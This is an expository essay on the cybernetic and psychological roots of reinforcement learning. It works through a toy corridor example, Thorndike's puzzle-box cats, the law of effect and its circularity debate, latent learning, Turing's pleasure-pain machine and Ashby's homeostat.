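# Goal-seeking adaptive elements and the cybernetic roots of reinforcement learning

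## What reinforcement learning is, and four questions to ask of each case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The reward indicates how well things went, but not what the system should have done instead. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to help train its Go-playing programs, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

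The idea is older than the computer. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded from animal experiments that satisfaction strengthens the response that came just before it and discomfort weakens it. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine with a pleasure signal and a pain signal. Cybernetics, the study of how machines and animals control themselves through feedback, emerged in the same years. In cybernetics, having a goal often meant holding some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, proposed instead that each neuron seeks as much as it can get of a local kind of pleasure. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton (1981) reported on three years of work at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst to find out whether Klopf's theory was worth pursuing. They wrote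 of "adaptive elements" rather than neurons because they thought it too early for a detailed model of the real cell.

Reward began in this history as a means of training an animal or a machine, and some researchers now think that having a purpose means seeking reward. We need a few terms to judge that claim, and a very small example will introduce them.

### A corridor with a reward at the end

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a door beyond C. The robot starts in A. At each step it moves forward or back, and a move back from A leaves it in A. Going through the door brings a reward of 10 and ends the run. All other steps bring a reward of 0.

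The robot's control program is the agent, a technical term that doesn't imply that the program has a mind. Everything the agent deals with is its environment, which here includes the corridor, the robot's own motors and whatever gives the 10. The cell the robot stands in is the state, and "forward" and "back" are the actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always forward" or "toss a coin at every step".

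Learning aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at A and always moves forward collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

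The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onward, given its policy. The three cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10 under "always forward", and about 4.3, 5.2 and 7.4 under the coin-tossing policy. Value differs from reward. The step from A to B earns no reward, but it is progress because B has a higher value than A. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state (for A, 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1), so a learner can check its prediction for one state against the next reward and its prediction for the next state, without waiting to reach the door. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error, which became central to the field in the 1980s.

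A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, how the robot reached B does not affect what happens when it moves forward from B.

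Small changes to the rewards or to γ can change the agent's task. If γ is 1, delay does not reduce the return. The coin-tossing robot needs 12 steps on average to get out and the steady one needs 3, but both end with a return of 10. If γ stays at 1 but the reward is 0 at the door and −1 for every step, the expected returns become −12 and −3. In a third version, γ is 0.9 and the reward at the door is 10, as before, but the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step, perhaps to encourage activity. Walking straight out now returns about 13.5, while pacing the corridor forever returns 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy is therefore never to leave, even if the designer wanted the robot to get out.

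### Grades and corrections

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, the learner receives corrections rather than rewards. Each training example comes with the right answer, and the learner adjusts itself to bring its own answer closer to that one. A reward evaluates the action taken without specifying the right one.

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives an everyday example of evaluation. A person with poor phone reception walks about, watching the signal indicator or repeating "Do you hear me now?" Each reading rates the current spot but doesn't show where to stand, or even which way to walk next. If a local said that the signal is good by the window, that would be correction, and the person would not need to try anywhere else. After a reading of three bars, the person still needs to try other spots, because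 three bars might be the best the building offers or the worst.

A learner that gets only grades must therefore try actions whose outcomes it cannot foresee, which takes time away from the best action it has found so far. The field calls this the conflict between exploration and exploitation, and it hardly arises when the examples come with the right answers. Such a learner improves by remembering the results of its trials. The caller who has found the window, for example, goes straight there next time. So Barto and Dietterich describe reinforcement learning as search combined with long-term memory, in which experience shortens the search and may eventually make it unnecessary.

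A learner that receives only evaluations has more to work out than one that receives corrections, but the evaluator needs to know less. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the source of the reward, which the field calls the critic, to a film critic. A reviewer may be dissatisfied with a film without knowing what a better one would look like, and could even grade it without seeing it, from its effect on an audience. Similarly, the critic in reinforcement learning can judge a bodily movement without any information about the nerve signals that produced it. A teacher who supplies corrections must already know the answers. Barto and Sutton saw a dilemma in this, because systems that learn from such a teacher can solve only problems that somebody has already largely solved.

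The two kinds of signal are easy to confuse when there are only two possible actions. A learner that answers "yes" and is told "wrong" can infer that the answer was "no". Barto and Sutton made this point about the perceptron, an early neural network. In their view it received corrections, although many people took it for a trial-and-error learner. The inference works only if the feedback is reliable. Suppose one slot machine pays out one time in ten and another two times in ten. A player who takes every loss as proof that the other machine was the right choice will keep switching and never settle on the better one. To find it, the player has to record the results from both machines and compare them.

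Corrections can always be turned into grades by giving more reward for smaller errors, although this makes the learner's problem harder for no obvious gain. Barto and Dietterich argue that grades cannot, in general, be turned into corrections, because a grade does not contain the correct answer.

### Looking for a name and looking for the best word

A related distinction is how much the searcher knows in advance about the target. Barto and Sutton contrast two tasks. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory already knows the name and has to find the right page, so the search can stop as soon as the name turns up. Someone looking for the most expressive adjective for a phrase can easily write the word down, but knows in advance only that it is better than the other candidates. Ideally, this search should continue until the writer has considered every adjective.

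They call the first kind of problem error correction and the second extremum search, an extremum being a maximum or a minimum. When the target is known, the distance from it defines an error that can guide the search. A thermostat's target is its setting, and its error is the gap between that setting and the thermometer reading. The thermostat switches the furnace on or off to close the gap, then does nothing until the room temperature drifts. A system engaged in extremum search has no such resting point, because there may always be something better among the options it has not tried, and continuing to search improves its chances of finding it.

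Error correction can be described as extremum search, since a thermostat can be said to minimize its error. Barto and Sutton accept this description but deny that it shows much. The error a thermostat deals with normally has one lowest point, or several equally low ones, and every step that reduces the error leads towards one of them. In a building where the temperature depends on the furnace in some irregular way, the thermostat can settle at the wrong point. An arbitrary reward may be irregular too, so methods that succeed at error correction may fail at maximizing reward.

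Real searchers often settle for less than the best. The caller stops at a signal that is good enough, and the writer has a deadline. Barto and Dietterich reply to this objection that a stopping rule is a practical matter, while their distinction is a logical one. Whether an entry reads "Adam Smith" depends on that entry alone, but whether a spot has the best signal depends on all the other spots too. The reply seems right unless the goal itself changes, since a caller who wants only three bars can recognise success on sight.

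### From training signal to purpose, and the four questions

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, called the reward. This turns a training signal into a definition of purpose, for people and animals as well as robots. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) connects the hypothesis to John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both claims are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The hypothesis is disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions, and Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no reward of the usual kind can express certain tasks, including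 some that involve aversion to risk.

In the hypothesis, the word "reward" covers several things that the earlier machines and theories kept separate or did without. Four questions distinguish these things, and they apply equally to a cat in a box, a neuron and a language model.

1. What does the evaluation grade? It may be one response, one firing of a cell, or a whole game. In the corridor the 10 falls on the last step alone, and only the return spreads it over the walk. If a critic sees nothing but consequences, as in Barto's example of bodily movement, then the thing it grades and the thing that learning changes can lie a long way apart.

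2. Who or what issues the evaluation? By convention anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so the reward always comes from outside the agent, even when the same skull or the same computer holds both. The convention is useful bookkeeping, but it does not settle whose standard the reward expresses. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which the preferences are the agent's own and the case in which they belong to a designer.

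3. Is it one number, and does it add up over time? Barto and Sutton started from something weaker, an order of preference among the inputs a system might receive. A single number puts all inputs in one line. Several separate measures, say speed and safety, may leave pairs of outcomes of which neither is better and which are not equal either, and then it is unclear what "best" means until someone fixes a rate of exchange. Adding up over time demands still more. A ranking can say that 10 beats 2, but whether the robot should leave the corridor depended on how many 2s make up for a 10. In 1981 Barto and Sutton set that matter aside for most of their analysis and considered preferences among momentary inputs only, while admitting that this left out the conflict between short-term and long-term goals.

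4. Can the system recognise its goal when it gets there? A thermostat can, in the limited sense that its error falls to zero. For the robot the answer depends on what one takes its goal to be. Reaching the door is an unmistakable event. Obtaining the largest possible return is not, since a return of 8.1 carries no mark to show that no other policy would have brought 9.

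## Thorndike's cats and the law of effect

The robot in the corridor receives a number that its designer chose, but an animal's behaviour can change without one. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and studied how their behaviour changed after they had got out and eaten. His *Animal Intelligence* (1911) reprints his original 1898 report and adds an essay that states the law of effect.

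Much of the evidence about animal minds at the time came from anecdotes. Thorndike objected that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone reporting it to a scientific magazine, while one dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a well-known story. An experimenter could put several animals in the same situation many times and record the failures too.

### Boxes and escape times

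Thorndike's usual box was about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. He put a hungry cat inside and left food outside where the cat could see it. To open the door, the cat had to pull a wire loop hung six inches above the floor in box A, turn a wooden button in box C, or press a thumb latch and push the door in box G. Box K required three separate acts, involving a platform, a string and a bar.

Thorndike used twelve cats, nearly all under a year old, and kept them in what he called "practically utter hunger". He also tested three dogs and some chicks. He recorded how long each cat took to perform the act that opened the door. If a cat had not done so after ten or fifteen minutes, he usually took it out without feeding it.

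Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at every opening instead of inspecting the box. They sometimes kept this up for eight or ten minutes without a pause, until a paw happened to catch the loop. Over further trials the useless movements disappeared, and eventually the cats went for the loop as soon as they were inside.

Cat 12 took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds to escape from box A in its first six trials, and 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds in the last six of its 24 trials. Averaged over successive blocks of six trials, its times were about 64, 20, 10 and 7 seconds. Most of the improvement came early, but it was uneven, with the third escape taking three times as long as the second. Every cat that Thorndike tried in boxes A and C learned to get out, but only three of eight learned to work the thumb latch.

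### The case against reasoning

Thorndike included the thumb latch because of the naturalist George Romanes, who had watched his coachman's cat open a latched stable door. Romanes concluded that the cat must have reasoned that a paw could do what a hand did. All eight of Thorndike's cats pressed the latch down as they struggled. Five also got the door open, and three came to do so regularly. An occasional cat could therefore learn to open a stable door by accident.

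He also argued from the shape of the curves that the cats were not reasoning. If a cat had worked out how the latch operated, its escape times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. Cat 1 got out of the latch box in 50 seconds on its fourth trial. It escaped three more times, with failures in between, and then failed four times in a row, the last time after an hour. Cats also did not learn from watching other cats escape, or from having Thorndike press the latch with their paws. He took the gradual curves to represent "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

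This is strong evidence against Romanes, whose argument assumed that a cat could not learn such a thing any other way. It is weaker evidence that cats cannot reason at all, because some of the boxes gave them little to reason about. In one version of the loop box, the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it. Thorndike also accepted that a very simple act might produce a sudden drop in the curve without any inference, so the curves cannot show whether a cat reasoned in the easy cases.

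Box Z had no mechanism. Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for other cats, scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although licking has no natural connection with opening a door. The lick then shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two motions of the tongue, and Thorndike did not know why. Part of the explanation may be that Thorndike could accept even a slight lick, whereas a loop in other boxes had to move far enough to free a bolt.

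### Selecting and connecting

According to the law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

Thorndike also called this "learning by selecting and connecting", and Barto treats the two parts separately. Selecting requires a variety of responses to choose from according to their consequences, much as natural selection requires a variety of organisms. The responses don't have to be random, and Thorndike denied that his cats' movements were. They came from instinct and from experience in earlier boxes. For example, a cat that had clawed its way out of one box clawed more in the next.

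Connecting ties the selected response to a situation. The cat learns to claw at a particular loop when it sees the inside of a particular box. Evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection, typically don't link responses to situations, and Barto regards this as a difference between them and reinforcement learning.

Some of Thorndike's contemporaries thought repetition might be enough to explain learning. The zoologist Herbert Jennings proposed that when an animal often passes through the same series of states, the series shortens by itself until the first state leads straight to the last. Thorndike replied that schoolboys who practise counting do not start to say "1, 2, 10". He did accept a law of exercise, by which repetition strengthens a connection. But repetition strengthens whatever the animal repeats, including useless clawing, so something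 about the result has to favour pulling the loop.

The result also has to come soon after the act. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He expected a cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last. He also thought the cat's attention mattered. A cat that turns the button with its nose while clawing at a gap would learn less from its success than one attending to its nose.

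So the evaluation in these experiments applies to one response, or to whatever the cat was mainly doing just before the door opened. Thorndike decided which response would work, while the cat's own condition made the outcome satisfying. His law treats satisfaction as a matter of degree, but he had no unit for it and did not propose that an animal adds up satisfactions over time. In terms of the corridor example, the law describes direct changes to the policy and includes nothing like the value of a cell.

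Thorndike distinguished what satisfies an animal from what is good for it. He listed overeating and alcoholic intoxication among the potent satisfiers of human beings. His provisional explanation was that each neuron maintains the connections that favour its own life processes, such as taking in food, and weakens those that hinder them. Learning would then serve the momentary interests of the animal's neurons, and would serve the whole animal only to the extent that its interests matched theirs. Klopf later proposed that single neurons themselves learn according to a law of effect.

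### Is the law circular?

The law depends on the word "satisfaction". A cat cannot report whether it is satisfied, so Thorndike defined the word by behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. An annoying state of affairs is one that the animal commonly avoids and abandons.

Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that this definition is nearly circular. A critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this rewording was probably not entirely fair, but he saw a real danger behind it. If the only evidence that fish satisfies a cat is that the cat repeats whatever brought it fish, then satisfaction cannot explain the repetition.

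One defence is that seeking and avoiding can be observed separately from learning. An experimenter could note that a cat approaches fish, eats it and resists removal, and then test whether fish strengthens the cat's tendency to pull a loop. The test could fail, so the law would have empirical content. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike's definition this way in 1948. But Postman's complaint about the practice still stood, since he found that Thorndike and his associates had made no significant attempt to identify satisfiers independently of the learning experiments.

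In 1950 Paul Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, offered an answer that needs no separate test of seeking. He was willing to define a reinforcer, the usual later word for a satisfier, by its effect on learning. His argument starts with a Martian scientist who knows nothing of pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of runs it nearly always turns right. A right turn brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also brings the rat to a cup of sunflower seeds. By varying these one at a time, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter, and only if the rat has not eaten recently.

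So far the Martian has a law about one response in one place:

On feeding schedule M, if stimulus S¹ follows response R in setting S, then R becomes stronger in S.

The next step is to test the seeds on other responses. If they also strengthen pulling a chain, pressing a lever and rolling a marble, they are what Meehl calls a trans-situational reinforcer, one that works on any response the animal can learn. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. It is not true by definition, because a stimulus might strengthen right turns but not lever pressing. His Strong Law adds that every learned increase in the strength of a response requires such a reinforcer. This could be false even if the Weak Law is true, and Meehl called it a "rash inductive leap".

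On this account, "the rat learned because it was reinforced" has the same form as "he fell ill because he was infected with the tuberculosis bacillus". The statement about the bacillus explains something because we know from other cases what the bacillus does, although it doesn't describe how the bacillus causes illness. Meehl allowed for exceptions. For example, it would be nearly impossible to use food to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it down, because the cat would eat the liver.

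Meehl's answer seems to resolve the circularity. Thorndike's experiments had already provided some of the evidence it requires, since the same outcome strengthened pulling, pressing and licking. But that outcome always combined freedom and food. Thorndike noticed that the cats paid little attention to the food and struggled mainly to get out, while the dogs wanted the food. His experiments therefore support the claim that something in the outcome acted as a reinforcer across several tasks, but they do not establish what it was.

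### What makes something a reinforcer?

Meehl's test identifies reinforcers one at a time. It does not show what sunflower seeds, water and a mate have in common, and psychologists disagreed about whether a theory of learning needed to explain that.

*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted psychology to rank with the physical sciences and to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial. He calculated with quantities such as drive and habit strength, each tied to observable events. He held that reinforcement was ultimately the reduction of a drive such as hunger or thirst. On this view, satisfaction has a natural end point, as with a thermostat. Food reinforces by reducing hunger, so it stops reinforcing when no hunger is left.

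Meehl doubted that anyone could yet specify the inner events that Hull's definition required. Even hunger was more than stomach contractions. Rats also learned to press a lever that turned off a light, and the company of another animal or the chance to explore could reinforce behavior. A drive theorist can assume a drive for each of these, but Postman's objection applies again if the only evidence for the drive is that the rat learned.

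B. F. Skinner avoided the problem by leaving the inner state out of the definition. He called a stimulus reinforcing if it strengthens the responses it follows. He treated hunger similarly. People speak of hunger to explain why a rat does not always eat the food in front of it, but the experimenter deals with how strongly the rat responds and with two operations that change this, feeding and fasting.

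According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016), Skinner began by recording how often a food-deprived rat opened the cover of a food tray. Each opening moved a pen up by one unit, so the slope of the line gave the rate of eating. In later experiments, the rat pressed a horizontal lever and received a pellet. Thorndike had to put his cat back in the box for every trial, while Skinner's rat could keep responding without interruption. Skinner called this kind of learning operant conditioning. It differs from Pavlovian conditioning, in which the food arrives whatever the animal does.

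Skinner's definition may be enough for an experimenter who wants to control behaviour, but it does not provide a common measure for food, water and company, or any reason to expect one.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

Hull and Skinner disagreed about what reinforcement is, but both considered it central to learning. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment that appeared to show learning without reinforcement. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted the blind alleys each rat entered. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found none until day 11.

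On day 12 the rats in the third group did as well as those that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008) reports that they went on to do better. By day 12 the regularly fed rats had received food eleven times and the third group only once. If each feeding strengthens the correct turns a little, one feeding should not have had as much effect as eleven. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had already learned the layout of the maze but had no reason to use what they knew until there was food at the end. This became known as latent learning.

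More broadly, Tolman opposed the theory that learning consists in strengthening connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the analogy its supporters favoured, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman thought that rats acquired something more like a map. The two theories explain an animal's purposeful behaviour differently. A cat that has only strengthened responses need not represent the food, because earlier trials have already suited its behaviour to getting it. A rat with a map can represent where the food is and choose a route to it.

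Suppose the designer of the corridor robot moves the reward of 10 from the door to cell A. If the robot has stored which moves lead to which cells, it can work out a new policy as soon as it learns of the change, but if it has only a strong tendency to go forward, it needs new trials to change that tendency.

The experiment did not prove that learning needs no reinforcement. Jensen's *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists the claim that it did among the books' persistent errors. Ormrod notes that the unfed rats improved somewhat before they found any food, so something else may have been reinforcing, perhaps being taken out of the maze at the end of each run. Hull's followers could also appeal to secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus becomes reinforcing through an earlier association with food or another reward.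 Meehl thought such explanations legitimate as long as further experiments could confirm them. Still, the results fit more easily with the view that the food mainly changed how the rats used what they had learned. That is a serious difficulty for the Strong Law, though the Weak Law could still hold.

### A reward delivered by electrode

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported a reward that met no obvious bodily need. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and connected them to a lever, so that pressing the lever sent a brief current into the brain. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour and largely stopped when the current was off. At some other sites the current made little difference, or the rats avoided the lever.

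The result was hard to explain by drive reduction, because the current supplied nothing the body lacked. It also suggested that ordinary rewards such as food, water and company might work through a common, measurable process in the brain, which the electrode set off directly.

But a common process would not by itself amount to a single scale of pleasure. The rats' pressing showed that the current was a reinforcer, but not what it felt like or whether it felt like anything. Different electrode sites might also have stood in for different rewards. To put food and current on one scale, an experimenter would have to let rats choose between various amounts of each and find that their choices fit a consistent rate of exchange. In the 1954 experiment the lever delivered only current, so the rats never made that choice.

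## Two machines of 1948: Turing's pleasure-pain machine and Ashby's homeostat

Thorndike's cats already wanted food and freedom. Machines have no such desires, so an engineer who hopes to make one learn by trial and error has to supply some way to separate good results from bad. Two designs from 1948 did this differently. Alan Turing gave his machine one input for pleasure and another for pain, and left a teacher to decide when to use them. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House in Gloucester, built the homeostat, a machine that changes its own connections whenever one of its parts moves past a fixed limit.

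### A table with blanks in it

Turing described his design in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, and Barto quotes its central rule. The machine works from a description of what to do in each configuration it can reach, but much of the description is missing at the start. Turing called such machines unorganised. When the machine reaches a configuration with no entry, it chooses an entry at random, records it tentatively and acts on it. A pain signal cancels all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

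For example, suppose the corridor robot's table has one blank entry for each of the cells A, B and C, and a teacher gives pleasure when the robot gets out and pain when it makes no progress. The last three columns below show the robot's table after each step, with a question mark for a tentative entry.

| Step | Robot in | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Random choice: forward | forward? | blank | blank |
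| 2 | B | Random choice: back | forward? | back? | blank |
| 3 | A | Follows the entry: forward | forward? | back? | blank |
| 4 | B | Follows the entry: back. Teacher gives pain | blank | blank | blank |
| 5 | A | Random choice: forward | forward? | blank | blank |
| 6 | B | Random choice: forward | forward? | forward? | blank |
| 7 | C | Random choice: forward, out of the door. Teacher gives pleasure | forward | forward | forward |

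By step 4 the robot is moving back and forth between A and B. Without the teacher it would do so forever, because a tentative entry stays in force until a signal comes. The pain signal breaks the cycle, but it also erases the entry for A, which was correct.

Pleasure is equally indiscriminate. If the teacher is pleased to see the robot reach C, so near the door, but gives the pleasure signal a moment late, after the robot has chosen "back", then "back" becomes the permanent entry for C. Pain cancels only tentative entries, so no later signal can stop the robot from shuttling between B and C.

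In Thorndike's law, greater satisfaction strengthens a connection more. In Turing's rule, a single pleasure signal makes a choice permanent, which is reasonable only if the signal is reliable. Of the two slot machines described earlier, one pays out twice as often as the other. If a payout counts as pleasure and a loss as pain, Turing's machine will choose between them at random until one pays and then stay with that one, so it will settle on the worse slot machine one time in three.

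### Why teaching by pleasure and pain is slow

Imagine a corridor of ten cells. The teacher gives pain and puts the robot back at the start after any wrong move, and gives pleasure only at the door. All ten random choices must then be right in a single run. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the robot will need about a thousand runs on average.

A teacher who gave pleasure after every right move could train the machine much faster. Each cell would take two choices on average, or twenty for the whole corridor, because the pleasure would make each right choice permanent before the machine made the next one. But this teacher would have to know the right move in every cell, and so could write out the table directly.

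Even then, each signal conveys at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single instruction could specify which of the sixteen possible moves in a cell is right. With these signals alone, the robot would need sixteen tries on average to find it, because it chooses afresh each time and may repeat a mistake.

Barto judges that Turing did little to develop the idea. Six years passed before Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer.

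### Survival as the standard

Ashby published an article on his machine in *Electronic Engineering* in 1948 and gave the full theory in his book *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952). He wanted to explain why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. His main example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it as if it were a mouse or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance, moving back when the fire flares up and closer when it dies down.

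We need a standard to say that the cat's behaviour is better. Ashby rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, arguing that "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. Turing's machine has only that kind of standard, since its entries are right if they please the teacher.

Ashby proposed survival as the standard for adaptive behaviour. If a man's hair goes from four inches long to one, nothing important has happened, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30, he will soon die. Ashby called blood pressure an essential variable, meaning one closely tied to the animal's survival. Body temperature and blood sugar are others. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within the limits the body can stand.

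He then argued that adaptation in this sense is the same thing as stability. Shivering when cold and sweating when hot bring an animal's temperature back to normal, as a thermostat does for a room. The cat by the fire does the same by moving about. Ashby extended the argument to houses and motor cars. Windows and stoves, for example, keep a room's temperature even, and brakes limit the stress on passengers' bones.

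The definition is less convincing for things people do that make them less likely to survive. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He admitted that this was hard to answer and said he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He also set aside behaviour that serves the species rather than the individual.

### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

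Shivering is inborn, but the cat had to learn how to behave near a fire. A learning brain would be hard to design because the right action for one part depends on all the others. Ashby gives the example of an engine driver who closes the throttle by bending his elbow. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. So no nerve signal to the elbow is correct in itself, and a designer cannot specify each part separately.

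With the homeostat, Ashby demonstrated that a machine could find a workable combination without a designer's help. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swings from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three. The incoming currents push each unit's magnet one way or the other, so every magnet affects the others and, through them, itself. Depending on the direction and strength of the connections, the magnets either settle in the centre or swing further and further away.

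A stepping switch in each unit can control these connections. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The switches step through their positions in order, but Ashby took the values at those positions from a published table of random numbers.

A unit's switch moves only when its magnet has swung about 45 degrees from the centre. The switch then takes a step every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The pause between steps gives a good setting time to bring the magnet back before the switch moves again.

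The magnets represent the essential variables, and the 45-degree mark represents the limit at which the animal begins to change its behaviour. This limit has to lie inside the limit that would kill the animal, or the change will come too late.

The homeostat has two levels of feedback. The currents pull the magnets back to the centre if the settings are suitable, and the switches change the settings if they are not. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. He compared it with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons, the flaps that control roll, are reversed. An ordinary automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the aeroplane crashed. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but would start trying other connections when it reached its limit.

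### One disturbance, step by step

The process is easiest to follow with a single unit that feeds its output back to itself. Let x be the magnet's distance from the centre and s the value at the switch's current position. Let p be the polarity of the connection, +1 or −1, which the operator can reverse by hand. In a simplified form that leaves out momentum, the magnet moves according to

dx/dt = p × s × x

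The magnet returns to the centre from either side if p × s is negative, but any small displacement grows if p × s is positive. For example, if p is +1 and s is −0.5, the product is −0.5 and the unit is stable. Reversing the polarity changes p to −1 and the product to +0.5, so the unit is unstable until the switch reaches a position where s is positive.

Ashby recorded a run of this kind. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned. He then reversed the polarity, and the magnet ran past the limit. The switch stepped once, the new value happened to be suitable, and the magnet came back to the centre. After a second reversal the next three positions failed, but the fourth restored stability.

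In a homeostat with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The switch in unit 1 then settled at a value that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which compensated for the change.

Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of when he built it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, the switches moved, and the magnets settled again under new settings. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on the designer foreseeing each disturbance, although a machine with four magnets is far simpler than a brain.

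### Punishing the homeostat

The homeostat does not strengthen a successful setting the way success strengthens a response in Thorndike's law. Its switch moves only when the magnet crosses the limit, so a good setting lasts because nothing displaces it.

Ashby interpreted animal learning in the same way. He described an experiment in which O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that turned off the current. At first the rat jumped, squealed and bit the grill until it happened to press the pedal. After ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. According to Ashby, the shocks keep changing the connections in the rat's brain until one set leads it to the pedal, and then the changes stop.

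This explains why the rat ends up pressing the pedal, but not why animals usually improve gradually. Ashby acknowledged the difference. In the run with three failures, the homeostat failed completely until it reached the fourth position and succeeded completely after that. Thorndike's Cat 12, by contrast, kept getting faster over many trials.

Ashby also trained the homeostat. He pushed magnet 1 and wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way. Whenever magnet 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. Magnet 2 moved the wrong way in the first two tests and the right way in the next three.

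A teacher can therefore train a homeostat too, provided that the teacher can push one of its variables out of bounds. The teacher can use only the equivalent of pain. Ashby thought that most rewards, such as food, were things whose absence would act as a punishment. He admitted that the real mechanisms of reward were more complicated and still largely unknown, and he left them out.

Turing's pleasure signal protects what the machine has learned, and the homeostat has no equivalent. A homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another usually loses its first adaptation, and has to search again if it returns to the first environment. Turing's machine has the opposite defect, because it cannot revise a permanent entry. If the designer moved the corridor's door to the other end, the robot in the table above would keep going forward.

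### How long the search takes

Ashby found that a homeostat could cope with two environments if they alternated. Its switches would keep moving until they reached a setting that was stable in both, as happened in one of his recorded runs. But this search becomes impractically long as the number of environments grows. Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the chances are independent. A setting that is stable in N environments then turns up once in 10ᴺ tries on average. At ten tries a second, finding one would take about a minute and a half for three environments and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

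Adding more units raises a similar problem. Ashby concluded that a homeostat enlarged to the scale of the human brain would have practically no chance of finding a stable setting, yet an infant becomes a competent adult in about twenty years.

Ashby's remedy was to drop the assumption that everything affects everything else. If a large system consists of many small ones, each can find its own stable setting and keep it while the others go on searching. In the ten-cell corridor, the robot needed about a thousand runs when all the choices had to be right at once, but only about twenty choices when it could keep each success separately. This works only if each part has its own test. In the corridor, the teacher has to supply a test for every cell, and in Ashby's scheme each small system needs its own variables and limits.

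The homeostat's method can also fail because limits in the wrong place leave a system defenceless. Ashby saw a parallel in a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Sudden dangers defeat the method too, because the homeostat changes nothing until a limit has been crossed. Ashby thought these failures supported the comparison with living things, since animals fail in similar ways. A hunting cat, for instance, exploits this weakness in its prey by keeping the scene peaceful until the last moment. The parallel is suggestive, but many other kinds of machine would also fail to anticipate a sudden danger.

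### Where the purpose lies

In Turing's machine, the pleasure or pain signal applies to every choice that is still tentative when it arrives. In the homeostat, the evaluation covers the combined effect of all the connections, although each switch responds only to its own magnet. The switch that moves may not belong to the unit where the trouble began, but a change in one connection can make up for a fault in another.

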